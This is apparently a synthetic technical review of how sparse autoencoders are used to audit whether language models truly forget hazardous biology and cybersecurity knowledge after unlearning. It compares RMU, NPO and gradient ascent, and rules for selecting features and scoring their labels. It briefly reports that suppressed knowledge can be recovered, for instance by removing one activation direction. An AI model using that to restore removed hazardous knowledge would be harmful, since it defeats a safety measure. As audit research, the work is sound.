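# Sparse autoencoder feature audits of language models after unlearning

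## Unlearning, residual knowledge and sparse autoencoders

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The idea began with privacy. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a company cannot delete a single record from a neural network, because training spreads the record's influence over the network's weights. Retraining from scratch without the record would work, but few developers are willing to pay for it. More recently, researchers have also tried to use unlearning to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

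Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge in one dataset, the forget set, while preserving the knowledge in another, the retain set. The original model is the model before unlearning, and the unlearned model is the model after it.

A feature audit examines the internal activations of an unlearned model. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called an activation vector. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions respond to recognisable topics. The auditor picks the ones tied to the forgotten topic and measures whether they still activate. Few published studies run such an audit directly on a language model, and much of the relevant evidence comes from image models, toy networks, or SAEs used for other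 purposes.

### What a test score leaves open

Developers usually judge unlearning by asking the model questions about the topic it was meant to forget and counting the correct answers. A low count can mean either removal, where the procedure eliminated the knowledge, or suppression, where the model still stores the knowledge but something blocks its expression. Residual knowledge is any target knowledge that an unlearned model still holds, expressed or not.

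Suppose one librarian deletes a book's entry from the catalogue but leaves the book on its shelf, while a librarian at another library deletes the entry and pulps the book. However many times a reader searches the catalogues, the results will be the same in both libraries, but checking the shelves will show which one still has the book.

The distinction between suppressing knowledge and removing it matters because suppressed knowledge can come back. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioural suppression as blocking an output while the target's influence stays potentially recoverable, and adds that a refusal alone does not establish removal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) points out that data-protection law may demand real removal, while a developer who only wants to filter harmful answers may find suppression enough.

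Exact unlearning is a strict standard for removal. As Xu and colleagues define it, the unlearned weights must follow the same probability distribution as the weights of a retain-only model, which is a reference model trained without the forget set. Matching that model's answers on a finite list of prompts is a much weaker condition. The exact standard can't be applied in some of the cases people care about most. For example, nobody can list every document that taught a model virology, so a retain-only model can't be trained for comparison.

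### The test sets

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the experts who wrote the questions asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. The biology forget set contains the research papers from which the writers drew questions, but not the questions, so unlearning has to generalise from one to the other. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the benchmark to evaluate a new method.

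A model scores about 25 per cent on four-choice questions if it guesses or always prints "A", whatever it has stored. Even a score well above chance is only rough evidence of what a model has stored. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, gave the 1,273 biology questions to gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and it answered 560 (44 per cent) correctly. When they shuffled the answer options into all 24 possible orders, it answered only 172 questions (13.5 per cent) correctly in every order. They ran their unlearning tests on those 172 alone, because the model may never have stored the answers to the others.

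*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and uses invented facts. It contains profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 profiles, then tries to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. TOFU's great advantage is that a retain-only model takes little compute to make, because the facts enter only through this fine-tuning. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues first tested unlearned effectively when compared with the retain-only model. The disadvantage for an audit is that an SAE trained on ordinary text was not trained on text about these authors, so it is unlikely to have a direction for any of them.

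RWKU (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 famous real people. Models learn about them during ordinary training, so an SAE is more likely to represent them. The drawback, as with WMDP, is that no retain-only model exists for comparison.

### Three unlearning objectives

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set $D_f$, which amounts to minimising

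$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The log-probability of the forbidden answer has no lower bound, so gradient ascent keeps pushing it down long after the model has stopped giving that answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting deterioration catastrophic collapse. Models in this state tend to write gibberish. On the smallest TOFU task, the model trained with gradient ascent came closest to the retain-only model at the sixth update and then deteriorated drastically.

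Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, compares the current model with the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The added 1 bounds the loss from below. The loss's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a factor, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start. With $\beta=1$, the factor is about 0.02 once the answer's probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value, so training barely lowers the probability further. In a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that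 number under NPO. When the task was to forget a tenth of TOFU, NPO combined with a loss on the retain set was the only method that both came statistically close to the retain-only model and largely preserved general ability. When asked about a forgotten author, the model wrote fluent sentences in the usual form but with the wrong facts.

Both losses depend only on output probabilities. Any weight change that makes the answer improbable will satisfy them, including one that detects the question near the last layer and diverts the reply. Ren and colleagues class the two methods as removal-intended, but they also review findings that many such methods may in practice suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

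Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on activations instead. Li and colleagues choose a layer $\ell$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\big\|M_{\text{upd}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|_2^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\big\|M_{\text{upd}}(t)-M_{\text{frz}}(t)\big\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $M_{\text{upd}}(t)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for token $t$ in the model under training, and $M_{\text{frz}}(t)$ is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original. $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the forget and retain texts. $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector with a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, $c$ scales it, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The first term pushes the activations of all forget-set tokens towards the single point $c\mathbf{u}$. The second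 keeps activations on the retain set $D_r$, in practice Wikipedia text, close to their original values. Training updates only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent. The best of three other methods cut the biology score to 43.8 and lowered the MMLU score by about seven points. RMU also weakened some harmless knowledge, including introductory virology and basic computer security.

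How RMU changes the geometry of activations matters for an audit. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) splits the forget term into two parts: the squared distance from the average forget-set vector to $c\mathbf{u}$, and the spread of the individual vectors around that average. Minimising the sum shrinks both, so in the limit a sentence about anthrax and a sentence about gene splicing yield the same vector at layer $\ell$. But Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found that the forget term fails to converge when the activations are already longer than $c$, which makes RMU weaker at middle and late layers. Their variant adapts $c$ to the length of the activations.

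The vector $c\mathbf{u}$ probably does not point towards any meaningful concept. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any given concept direction. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size in Zephyr-7B, their bound implies that the chance of a cosine above 0.1 is less than three in a billion. However, the proof assumes a direction drawn evenly from the whole sphere, whereas Li and colleagues draw each entry of $\mathbf{u}$ between 0 and 1. Because all the entries are positive, $\mathbf{u}$ always lies about 30 degrees from the diagonal on which every entry is equal. A concept direction that leans towards that diagonal would not be perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$, so auditors would do better to measure the angle than to assume it is close to 90 degrees.

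There is good reason to suspect that RMU suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, and Ren and colleagues class it as suppression-intended. RMU doesn't change the weights after layer $\ell$, so they still store whatever they stored before. Li and colleagues looked for residual knowledge with linear probes (linear classifiers trained on activations) and found accuracy only slightly better than chance. But Farrell and colleagues report that Arditi and Chughtai (2024) recovered a significant fraction of the lost knowledge by deleting a single direction from the model's intermediate activations. The two findings are compatible if the added vector masks the signal a probe needs but leaves the underlying mechanism intact. Farrell and colleagues also found that gemma-2b-it answered "A" to 62 per cent of questions after RMU, against 25 per cent before, and such a bias lowers a test score even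 if no knowledge is lost.

### How a sparse autoencoder reads an activation

An SAE takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes

$$\mathbf{f}=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,\qquad \mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}.$$

The first equation, the encoder, gives each feature $i$ an activation $f_i$, which is zero for most features on most tokens. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by summing the decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each scaled by its feature's activation. The full set of directions is the dictionary. The reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}$ is the part of the vector that the SAE does not reproduce.

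SAEs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest.
- JumpReLU sets everything at or below a learned threshold to zero and keeps larger values unchanged.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and discards the others.

Training makes the reconstruction error small while keeping few features active. ReLU and JumpReLU versions need a penalty term to limit the number of active features, while TopK versions limit it through the choice of $k$.

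As a toy example, suppose the activation is $\mathbf{x}=(3,\,1,\,0.2)$ and the dictionary has three features, labelled "viruses", "laboratory methods" and "sport", with directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(-0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ respectively. The encoder uses the same directions, with a bias of $-0.5$ for each feature, and there is no decoder bias. The values before $\sigma$ are $2.5$, $0.5$ and $-1.5$. ReLU turns them into $\mathbf{f}=(2.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, so the reconstruction is $(2.5,\,0.5,\,0)$ and the error is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.2)$, with a length of about 0.73. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, or TopK with $k=1$, would also drop "laboratory methods", increasing the error's length to about 1.14.

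The direction $\mathbf{u}=(0,0,1)$ is missing from the dictionary. If RMU pushes the same token's activation to $c\mathbf{u}$ with $c=10$, every value before $\sigma$ is $-0.5$, so all three features are zero and the error is the entire vector, with length 10. The "viruses" feature is no longer active, but this shows only that the activation moved somewhere the dictionary cannot describe.

Real dictionaries are far larger. One that Farrell and colleagues used for gemma-2-2b-it, a later Google model, has about 16,000 features at layer 3, about 59 of which are active on a typical token. Feature 9163 in an SAE they trained on gemma-2b-it, for example, responds to text about natural selection, mutation and fitness. Its activation reached 10.88 on the WMDP biology text and 2.6 on ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues wanted to use such features for unlearning rather than auditing.

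Training a dictionary is expensive, so most auditors depend on public ones. The best-known suites as of 2026 cover open models from the Gemma and Llama families. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) has JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and for some layers of the 27-billion one. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope (He et al., 2024) covers every layer of the Llama 3.1 8B base model with dictionaries of roughly 32,000 and 128,000 features. None of these suites covers Zephyr-7B, on which Li and colleagues ran their main RMU comparison, or Llama-2-7B-chat, on which Zhang and colleagues tested NPO. To examine those results, an auditor has to repeat the unlearning on a Gemma or Llama 3.1 model, or find or train another dictionary.

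### The steps of an audit

With a dictionary in hand, an audit runs as follows.

1. Choose the features. The auditor runs forget-set and retain-set text through the original model and looks for features that activate on the first and stay mostly quiet on the second.
2. Check the labels. A feature label is a short description, written by a person or a language model, of what a feature responds to. A feature labelled "dangerous pathogens" that really responds to Latin species names would spoil everything after this point.
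3. Read both models. The auditor feeds the same forget-set text to the original and the unlearned model and records the chosen features in each, along with the reconstruction error. The dictionary can be the one made for the original model, or a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained jointly on both.
4. Compare. Persistence is how much of a feature's original activation remains. In its simplest form it is a ratio of averages over forget-set tokens,
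$$P_i=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{t\in D_f} f_i\big(\mathbf{x}_{\text{unlearned}}(t)\big)}{\operatorname{mean}_{t\in D_f} f_i\big(\mathbf{x}_{\text{original}}(t)\big)}.$$
A value near 1 means the feature responds as before, and a value near 0 means it has gone quiet. In the toy example $P$ for "viruses" is exactly 0.
5. Test the reading against other evidence. The auditor can switch features off or restore them and watch the answers, train linear probes on the same activations, compare with a retain-only model where one exists, or try relearning, which means fine-tuning the unlearned model on a little data to see how quickly the knowledge returns.

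## Choosing the features to watch

A dictionary for a single layer can hold 16,000 or 65,000 features, and an auditor can watch only a small share of them. The published rules for choosing which to watch come from unlearning research, where researchers wanted features they could manipulate to make a model fail hazardous questions. An auditor has a slightly different aim, which is to find features whose continued activity would be a sign of residual knowledge. The rules still apply because they all favour features that respond more to the forget set than to the retain set.

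### Three selection rules

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for comparing SAEs, count how often each feature fires. Let $p_i^F$ and $p_i^R$ be the fractions of forget-set and retain-set tokens on which feature $i$ has an activation above zero. The rule discards every feature that fires too often on the retain set and keeps the $n$ features that fire most often on the forget set:

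$$S=\operatorname{top}_n\{\,i:\ p_i^R\le\tau\,\}\quad\text{ranked by } p_i^F.$$

The procedure follows Farrell and colleagues. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.001 or 0.01, $n$ is 10 or 20, and the frequencies come from 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each corpus. Karvonen and colleagues skip the tokens that mark the beginning, end and padding of a text, because some SAEs were not trained on them.

Other researchers take the strength of a feature's activation into account. Let $F_i$ and $R_i$ be the mean of the squared activation $f_i^2$ over forget-set and retain-set tokens. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, divide one by the other, keep the features with the highest ratios, and rank those by $F_i$:

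$$\rho_i=\frac{F_i}{\max(R_i,\varepsilon)},\qquad S=\operatorname{top}_K\{\,i:\ \rho_i\ge\tau\,\}\quad\text{ranked by } F_i.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\tau$ is now a percentile of all the ratios. In their biology experiments, $\tau$ was the 95th percentile, which leaves about 800 candidates from a dictionary of 16,000 features. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule in SSPU, which guides fine-tuning with the selected decoder directions.

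The simplest score is the gap, $s_i=F_i-R_i$. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, take the 64 features with the largest gaps. They say their scoring comes from SSPU, but SSPU divides the two means instead of subtracting them, so it can rank different features highest.

Suppose a dictionary has four features, each with a constant activation whenever it fires:

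| Feature | Forget set: share of tokens, activation | Retain set: share of tokens, activation | $F_i$ | $R_i$ | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| viral genes | 20%, 2 | 0.5%, 2 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.78 |
| disease | 10%, 8 | 2%, 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.005 | 1,280 | 6.4 |
| scientific prose | 60%, 5 | 30%, 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| a rare toxin | 0.1%, 10 | never fires | 0.1 | 0 | limited only by $\varepsilon$ | 0.1 |

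With $\tau=0.01$, the SAEBench rule drops "disease" and "scientific prose" because they fire too often on the retain set, and it puts "viral genes" first. The SSPU rule, with a cut-off anywhere between 2 and 40, drops only "scientific prose" and puts "disease" first because its activations on the retain set are so faint. The gap puts "scientific prose" first, even though it is the least specific of the four, because subtraction gives high scores to strong features that fire everywhere, as long as they fire somewhat more on the forget set. Under every rule, "a rare toxin" comes last among the features that survive, although an auditor might learn more from it than from the others.

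There is an argument for squaring the activations. Muhamed and colleagues suppose that setting a feature's activation from $f$ to zero shifts the model's output by $f\mathbf{v}_i$, where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed vector, and that the output has Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is then $f^2\|\mathbf{v}_i\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Averaging over tokens gives

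$$\text{influence}_i=\frac{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\operatorname{mean}_t f_i(t)^2.$$

The factor $\|\mathbf{v}_i\|^2$ differs from feature to feature, and none of the three rules includes it. It cancels from the ratio $F_i/R_i$, because both means belong to the same feature, but not from a ranking by $F_i$ or by the gap. The formula is only a rough guide, since a language model's output is a distribution over tokens and the layers between the feature and the output are not linear.

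Muhamed and colleagues also compared the rules by forcing the selected features to negative values whenever they fired, at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it. At equal strengths, features picked by squared activation gave 8 per cent lower accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on average, than features picked by frequency, with about the same MMLU score. This is a good reason to prefer squared activation for unlearning, but a weaker one for auditing. Karvonen and colleagues point out that pushing a few key features can change a model's behaviour even when many features share a concept. Ten features might therefore be enough to make the model answer wrongly, but an audit that watched only those ten could miss most of the topic's features.

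An auditor can even choose features without any forget-set text. Muhamed and colleagues searched the labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the 20 most relevant features for each. With a suitable threshold, unlearning with these features still beat RMU. But their method uses the features partly as a detector. If enough of a prompt's tokens activate any selected feature, the method sets all the selected features to a large negative value on every token. A feature that merely recognises biology text is good enough for detection, so the result doesn't show whether these features have anything to do with the facts a model is supposed to forget.

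If an auditor has labelled classes instead of two bodies of text, they can use other scores. For example, they can measure how well a feature's firing predicts the class, or how much more often it fires on people and places the model can recall facts about than on ones it can't.

### The retain text, the layer and the length of the list

Every rule depends on what the retain set contains. Wang and colleagues used WMDP's cybersecurity texts as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, and published the labels of the top 20 features for gemma-2-2b-it. Some are specific, such as feature 15331, "terms related to cyber threats and cybersecurity issues", and a feature for the identifiers that security researchers give to types of software weakness. Others have labels like "references to computing systems and technologies" or concern national security. Relatively little Wikipedia text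 is about computers, so almost any computing feature looks specific to the forget set. If an auditor watched these features, an unlearned model that still understood ordinary computing, as it should, would appear to have kept its hazardous knowledge.

A retain set on a neighbouring, harmless topic would filter out many of these features. For cybersecurity, it could be ordinary programming documentation. There is some evidence that selection still works when the two sets are close. In one test, Muhamed and colleagues used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a Harry Potter fan wiki as the retain set. With 20 features chosen by the ratio rule, the score on questions about the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while that on the retain set rose from 35.3 to 37.1.

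The choice of layer matters too. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope SAEs worked best for unlearning at earlier layers and were almost useless at layer 19 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and layer 31 of the 9-billion one. Wang and colleagues compared six layers of gemma-2-2b-it and found that steering features at layer 3 lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy the most. But steering a single cybersecurity feature at that layer also cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 43.75 to 0. Every later layer builds on layer 3, so the large drop in WMDP-Cyber accuracy may reflect general damage more than a good choice of features. An auditor would do better to watch several layers than to rely on the one where steering lowers accuracy the most.

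A longer list of features covers more of the topic but also includes more features that have other uses. Wang and colleagues varied the number of directions in SSPU from 50 to 1,000. On gemma-2-2b-it, the MMLU score barely changed. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell from 32.0 to 26.0 per cent, but MMLU also fell, from 65.7 to 56.6.

### Chance matches and held-out text

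When a dictionary is large and the texts are few, some features will seem to match the topic by luck. Suppose an auditor has 40 examples and labels each one "forget" or "retain" by tossing a coin, so that the labels mean nothing. The dictionary has 65,536 features, and each feature fires on any given example with probability one half, independently of all the others. A feature matches a label if it fires on a "forget" example or stays quiet on a "retain" example. The chance that it matches at least 32 of the 40 labels, or 80 per cent, is

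$$\sum_{k=32}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\,2^{-40}\approx 9.1\times 10^{-5}.$$

Multiplying by 65,536 gives 5.97, so about six features will match the meaningless labels at least 80 per cent of the time. An auditor who looked only at those six would think they had found the topic.

Real features are sparse, which changes the kind of mistake an auditor is likely to make. If half of the 40 examples have each label, a feature that fires on only three of them can't match 80 per cent of the labels, but it can easily get a misleadingly high ratio of forget score to retain score. The chance that all three examples fall on the forget side is $\binom{20}{3}/\binom{40}{3}$, or about 12 per cent, and the feature's retain score is then zero. Among 1,000 such features, about 115 would look perfectly specific to the forget set. Ranking by $F_i$ afterwards removes many of them, because they are rarely active, but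 it also lowers the rank of rare features that do belong to the topic.

Real features are also correlated, since several may respond to the same phrase, for example. Correlation doesn't change the average number of chance matches, but it makes them occur in groups, so one unlucky sample can produce dozens of features that seem to confirm one another.

The remedy is to choose features on one batch of text and test them on another. In the coin-toss example, the chance that any of the six lucky features would reach 80 per cent again on 40 fresh examples is about 1 in 1,800. The fresh batch must come from different documents, because tokens from the same paper share vocabulary and are far from independent.

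Testing on fresh documents from the same two sources will miss some mistakes. If the forget set consists of research papers and the retain set of encyclopedia articles, a feature for academic style will pass every time. A stricter test uses a different kind of text. Muhamed and colleagues chose features using research papers and Wikipedia text, then measured the share of tokens that activated them in multiple-choice questions. The share was typically much higher for WMDP biology questions than for MMLU questions in the same format, so these features were responding to more than academic style.

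### Selected directions against random ones

A feature can pass a held-out test and still have little to do with what the model knows. Seo and Kim checked whether selected directions affect a model's answers more than random ones do. They audited a suppression method they built from SAE features and did not measure persistence after ordinary unlearning. They ran RMU, gradient ascent and NPO on the same model only to compare test scores, and none of the three changed average WMDP-Cyber accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points.

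The model was LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. Instead of writing from left to right, it starts with a fully masked reply and fills in the tokens over repeated passes. Seo and Kim trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features and $k=32$ at layers 16, 24 and 30. They scored the features on 540 cybersecurity texts and 540 Wikipedia excerpts and took the 64 with the largest gaps at each layer. From the 64 decoder directions they computed $Q_\ell$, a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the same subspace. They then trained a small set of additional weights to minimise

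$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\sum_{\ell}\operatorname{mean}_t\big\|Q_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{x}_\ell(t)\big\|_2^2+\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}+10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCQ}}.$$

The first term shrinks the part of each activation vector that lies in the selected subspace, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this term. The second trains the model to fill in masked words in retain-set text. The third keeps the model's relative scores for the four answer letters on MMLU questions close to those of the original model.

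For comparison, Seo and Kim repeated the training with 64 random vectors at each layer, and with the decoder directions of 64 features drawn at random from the dictionary. These were the results at $\lambda=0.2$, in per cent:

| Directions penalised | WMDP-Cyber accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Empty answers to 100 cybersecurity questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.03 | 64.61 | 0 |
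| Random vectors | 32.36 | 62.19 | 90 |
| Random dictionary directions (mean of three draws) | 30.23 | 61.69 | not reported |
| Selected directions | 26.82 | 60.34 | 91 |

With the selected directions, WMDP-Cyber accuracy was 5.5 points lower than with random vectors (95 per cent interval 3.1 to 7.9). But random dictionary directions alone produced 12.8 of the 16.2 points of forgetting, and the selected directions also did the most damage to MMLU. Most of the advantage disappears when the damage to MMLU is about equal. Selected directions at $\lambda=0.05$ and random vectors at $\lambda=0.1$ both left MMLU at about 62.7, with WMDP-Cyber accuracy at 34.2 and 35.4 per cent respectively. The interval for that difference includes zero, and Seo and Kim picked the pair after seeing the test results.

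The empty answers are a more serious problem, because much of the apparent forgetting in the table comes from models that have almost stopped answering. When Seo and Kim asked the models to write out their answers, the model trained on selected directions returned nothing for 91 of 100 questions, and the one trained on random vectors returned nothing for 90. The multiple-choice score doesn't show this, because it only compares the probabilities of the four letters. In the original model, the four letters together typically had 98 per cent of the probability. After training on selected directions, they had 0.2 per cent. On 24 of the 100 questions, that model ranked the correct letter first but wrote nothing.

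Seo and Kim later repeated the comparison with three training seeds and a much weaker penalty, $\lambda=0.025$. This time random vectors did as well as selected directions. Average WMDP-Cyber accuracy was 41.10 per cent with random vectors, 41.17 with selected directions and 42.52 with random dictionary directions. The original model scored 43.02.

Seo and Kim also added a fairer control. Selected directions hold more of the activation than random vectors do, so the same $\lambda$ pushes harder on them. To equalise the push at the start of training, they multiplied $\lambda$ for the random vectors by the square root of the ratio of squared activation in the selected subspace to that in the random one. The multipliers were between 1.23 and 1.34, which means the selected subspaces held roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as much squared activation. With this correction, random vectors lowered WMDP-Cyber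 accuracy further than selected directions did, to 40.52 per cent, and MMLU accuracy fell by another 0.3 points.

In contrast, one more experiment favoured the selected directions. It used a newly trained SAE at layer 16 and a single seed. Training on selected directions lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 40.2 per cent, while corrected random vectors lowered it only to 42.6 per cent at nearly the same MMLU score. However, the model trained on selected directions also gave fewer valid answers. On this evidence, it would be unwise to assume that a direction is important for the forgotten topic because its activation differs greatly between the forget and retain sets.

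The same experiment shows that feature activation can fall sharply without a comparable loss of knowledge. At $\lambda=0.1$, training cut the squared activation in the selected subspace on forget-set text by 86 per cent, from 473 to 65, but WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell by less than five points, to 38.2 per cent. An auditor who watched only those directions would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost most of its knowledge of the topic.

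### When a feature and its direction disagree

Part of the explanation may be that a feature's activation and the activation along its decoder direction are different quantities. Seo and Kim give the example of a ReLU feature whose encoder and decoder both use the unit vector $\mathbf{d}$, with no bias. Suppose the model's activation is $1\,\mathbf{d}$ on forget-set text and $-3\,\mathbf{d}$ on retain-set text. The feature's activation is then 1 on the forget set and 0 on the retain set, because ReLU sets negative values to 0. The gap in squared activation is $1^2-0^2=+1$, so the rule classifies the feature as specific to the forget set. But the gap in squared length along $\mathbf{d}$ is $1^2-(-3)^2=-8$, so a penalty on everything along $\mathbf{d}$ would mainly affect the retain set.

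Seo and Kim found the same mismatch in LLaDA. On texts they had not used for selection, the selected features had more squared activation on the forget set than on the retain set, by about 457, 364 and 342 at the early, middle and late stages of writing a reply. Squared length within the selected subspace was larger on the forget set only at the late stage, with forget-minus-retain gaps of −905, −332 and +946.

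An auditor who only reads feature activations avoids this problem, because persistence uses the values after ReLU. The problem returns if the auditor tests a feature by deleting its whole direction from the model's activations. Setting the feature to zero removes only the positive part that the SAE attributes to it, but deleting the direction also removes the negative part, which may belong mostly to the retain set.

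### How stable the selection is

Seo and Kim also measured how much the list of selected features changes with the sample. They drew repeated samples from 48 texts in each corpus and compared the resulting lists using the Jaccard overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Lists from the same stage of writing had an average overlap between 0.49 and 0.54. For two lists of 64, that means about 43 shared features, so changing the sample alone replaced a third of the list. Lists from early and late stages had an overlap of only 0.14 to 0.26, or roughly 16 to 27 shared features.

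If different features fire at different stages of the reply, that may not mean the knowledge has moved between features, because the share of masked tokens also changes between stages and could by itself change which features fire. Using a separate set of directions for each stage did not clearly help. It lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy by 1.1 points compared with a single shared set, with an interval that just includes zero, and assigning the sets to the wrong stages made little difference. In the experiment with three seeds, the shared set did slightly better.

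The instability within a single stage is a concern for any audit, even though most language models don't write by filling in masks. Auditors can repeat the selection on several samples and keep the features that appear in most of them. They should also fix the selection rule, threshold and list length before examining the unlearned model. SAEBench tries several settings for each SAE and reports the one with the strongest unlearning among those that preserve 99 per cent of MMLU accuracy. That is reasonable for comparing SAEs, but an auditor who tried several lists on an unlearned model could report the one that gave the level of persistence they hoped to find.

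Random controls are just as useful when the unlearning method doesn't use SAEs. If persistence is 0.1 for the selected features and 0.15 for random ones, the method has probably disturbed the whole layer, and the low value for the selected features is weak evidence about the topic. The random features need to be about as active on forget-set text in the original model as the selected ones. In a dictionary like Seo and Kim's, where 32 of 65,536 features are active on each token, the average feature fires on one token in 2,048. A uniform draw would consist mostly of features that were barely active in the original model, and dividing by their tiny original activations would make the control meaningless.

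## How far feature labels can be trusted

Selection rules give an auditor a list of feature numbers, but the auditor also needs labels to say what it means when one of those features persists. A dictionary has too many features for people to label, so language models write most labels in public catalogues. These labels can be wrong, and even an accurate one may describe something the model is supposed to keep after unlearning.

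### How a label is made and scored

The standard procedure comes from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues' *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran 10 million tokens of text through the models they studied and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the activating tokens, listed how strongly the feature fired on each, and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description of the pattern.

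A second language model then tests the label by using it to predict where the feature fires on new text. There are three common scores:

- Detection: the scorer reads whole passages and judges which ones activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.
- Simulation: the scorer predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.

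Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels against 700 passages. The scores' rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so all three are useful but imperfect substitutes for human judgement.

Feature labels typically get modest detection scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) labelled dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small research model. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and only a quarter of labels scored above 0.8.

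A balanced test like this also makes labels look better than they are, because most features rarely fire on ordinary text. Suppose a label lets the scorer correctly classify 80 per cent of activating passages and 80 per cent of the others, which gives a score of 0.8. If the feature fires on one passage in 100, then out of 10,000 passages the scorer correctly picks 80 of the 100 that activate it and wrongly picks 1,980 of the 9,900 that don't. Only about 4 per cent of the passages the scorer picks activate the feature.

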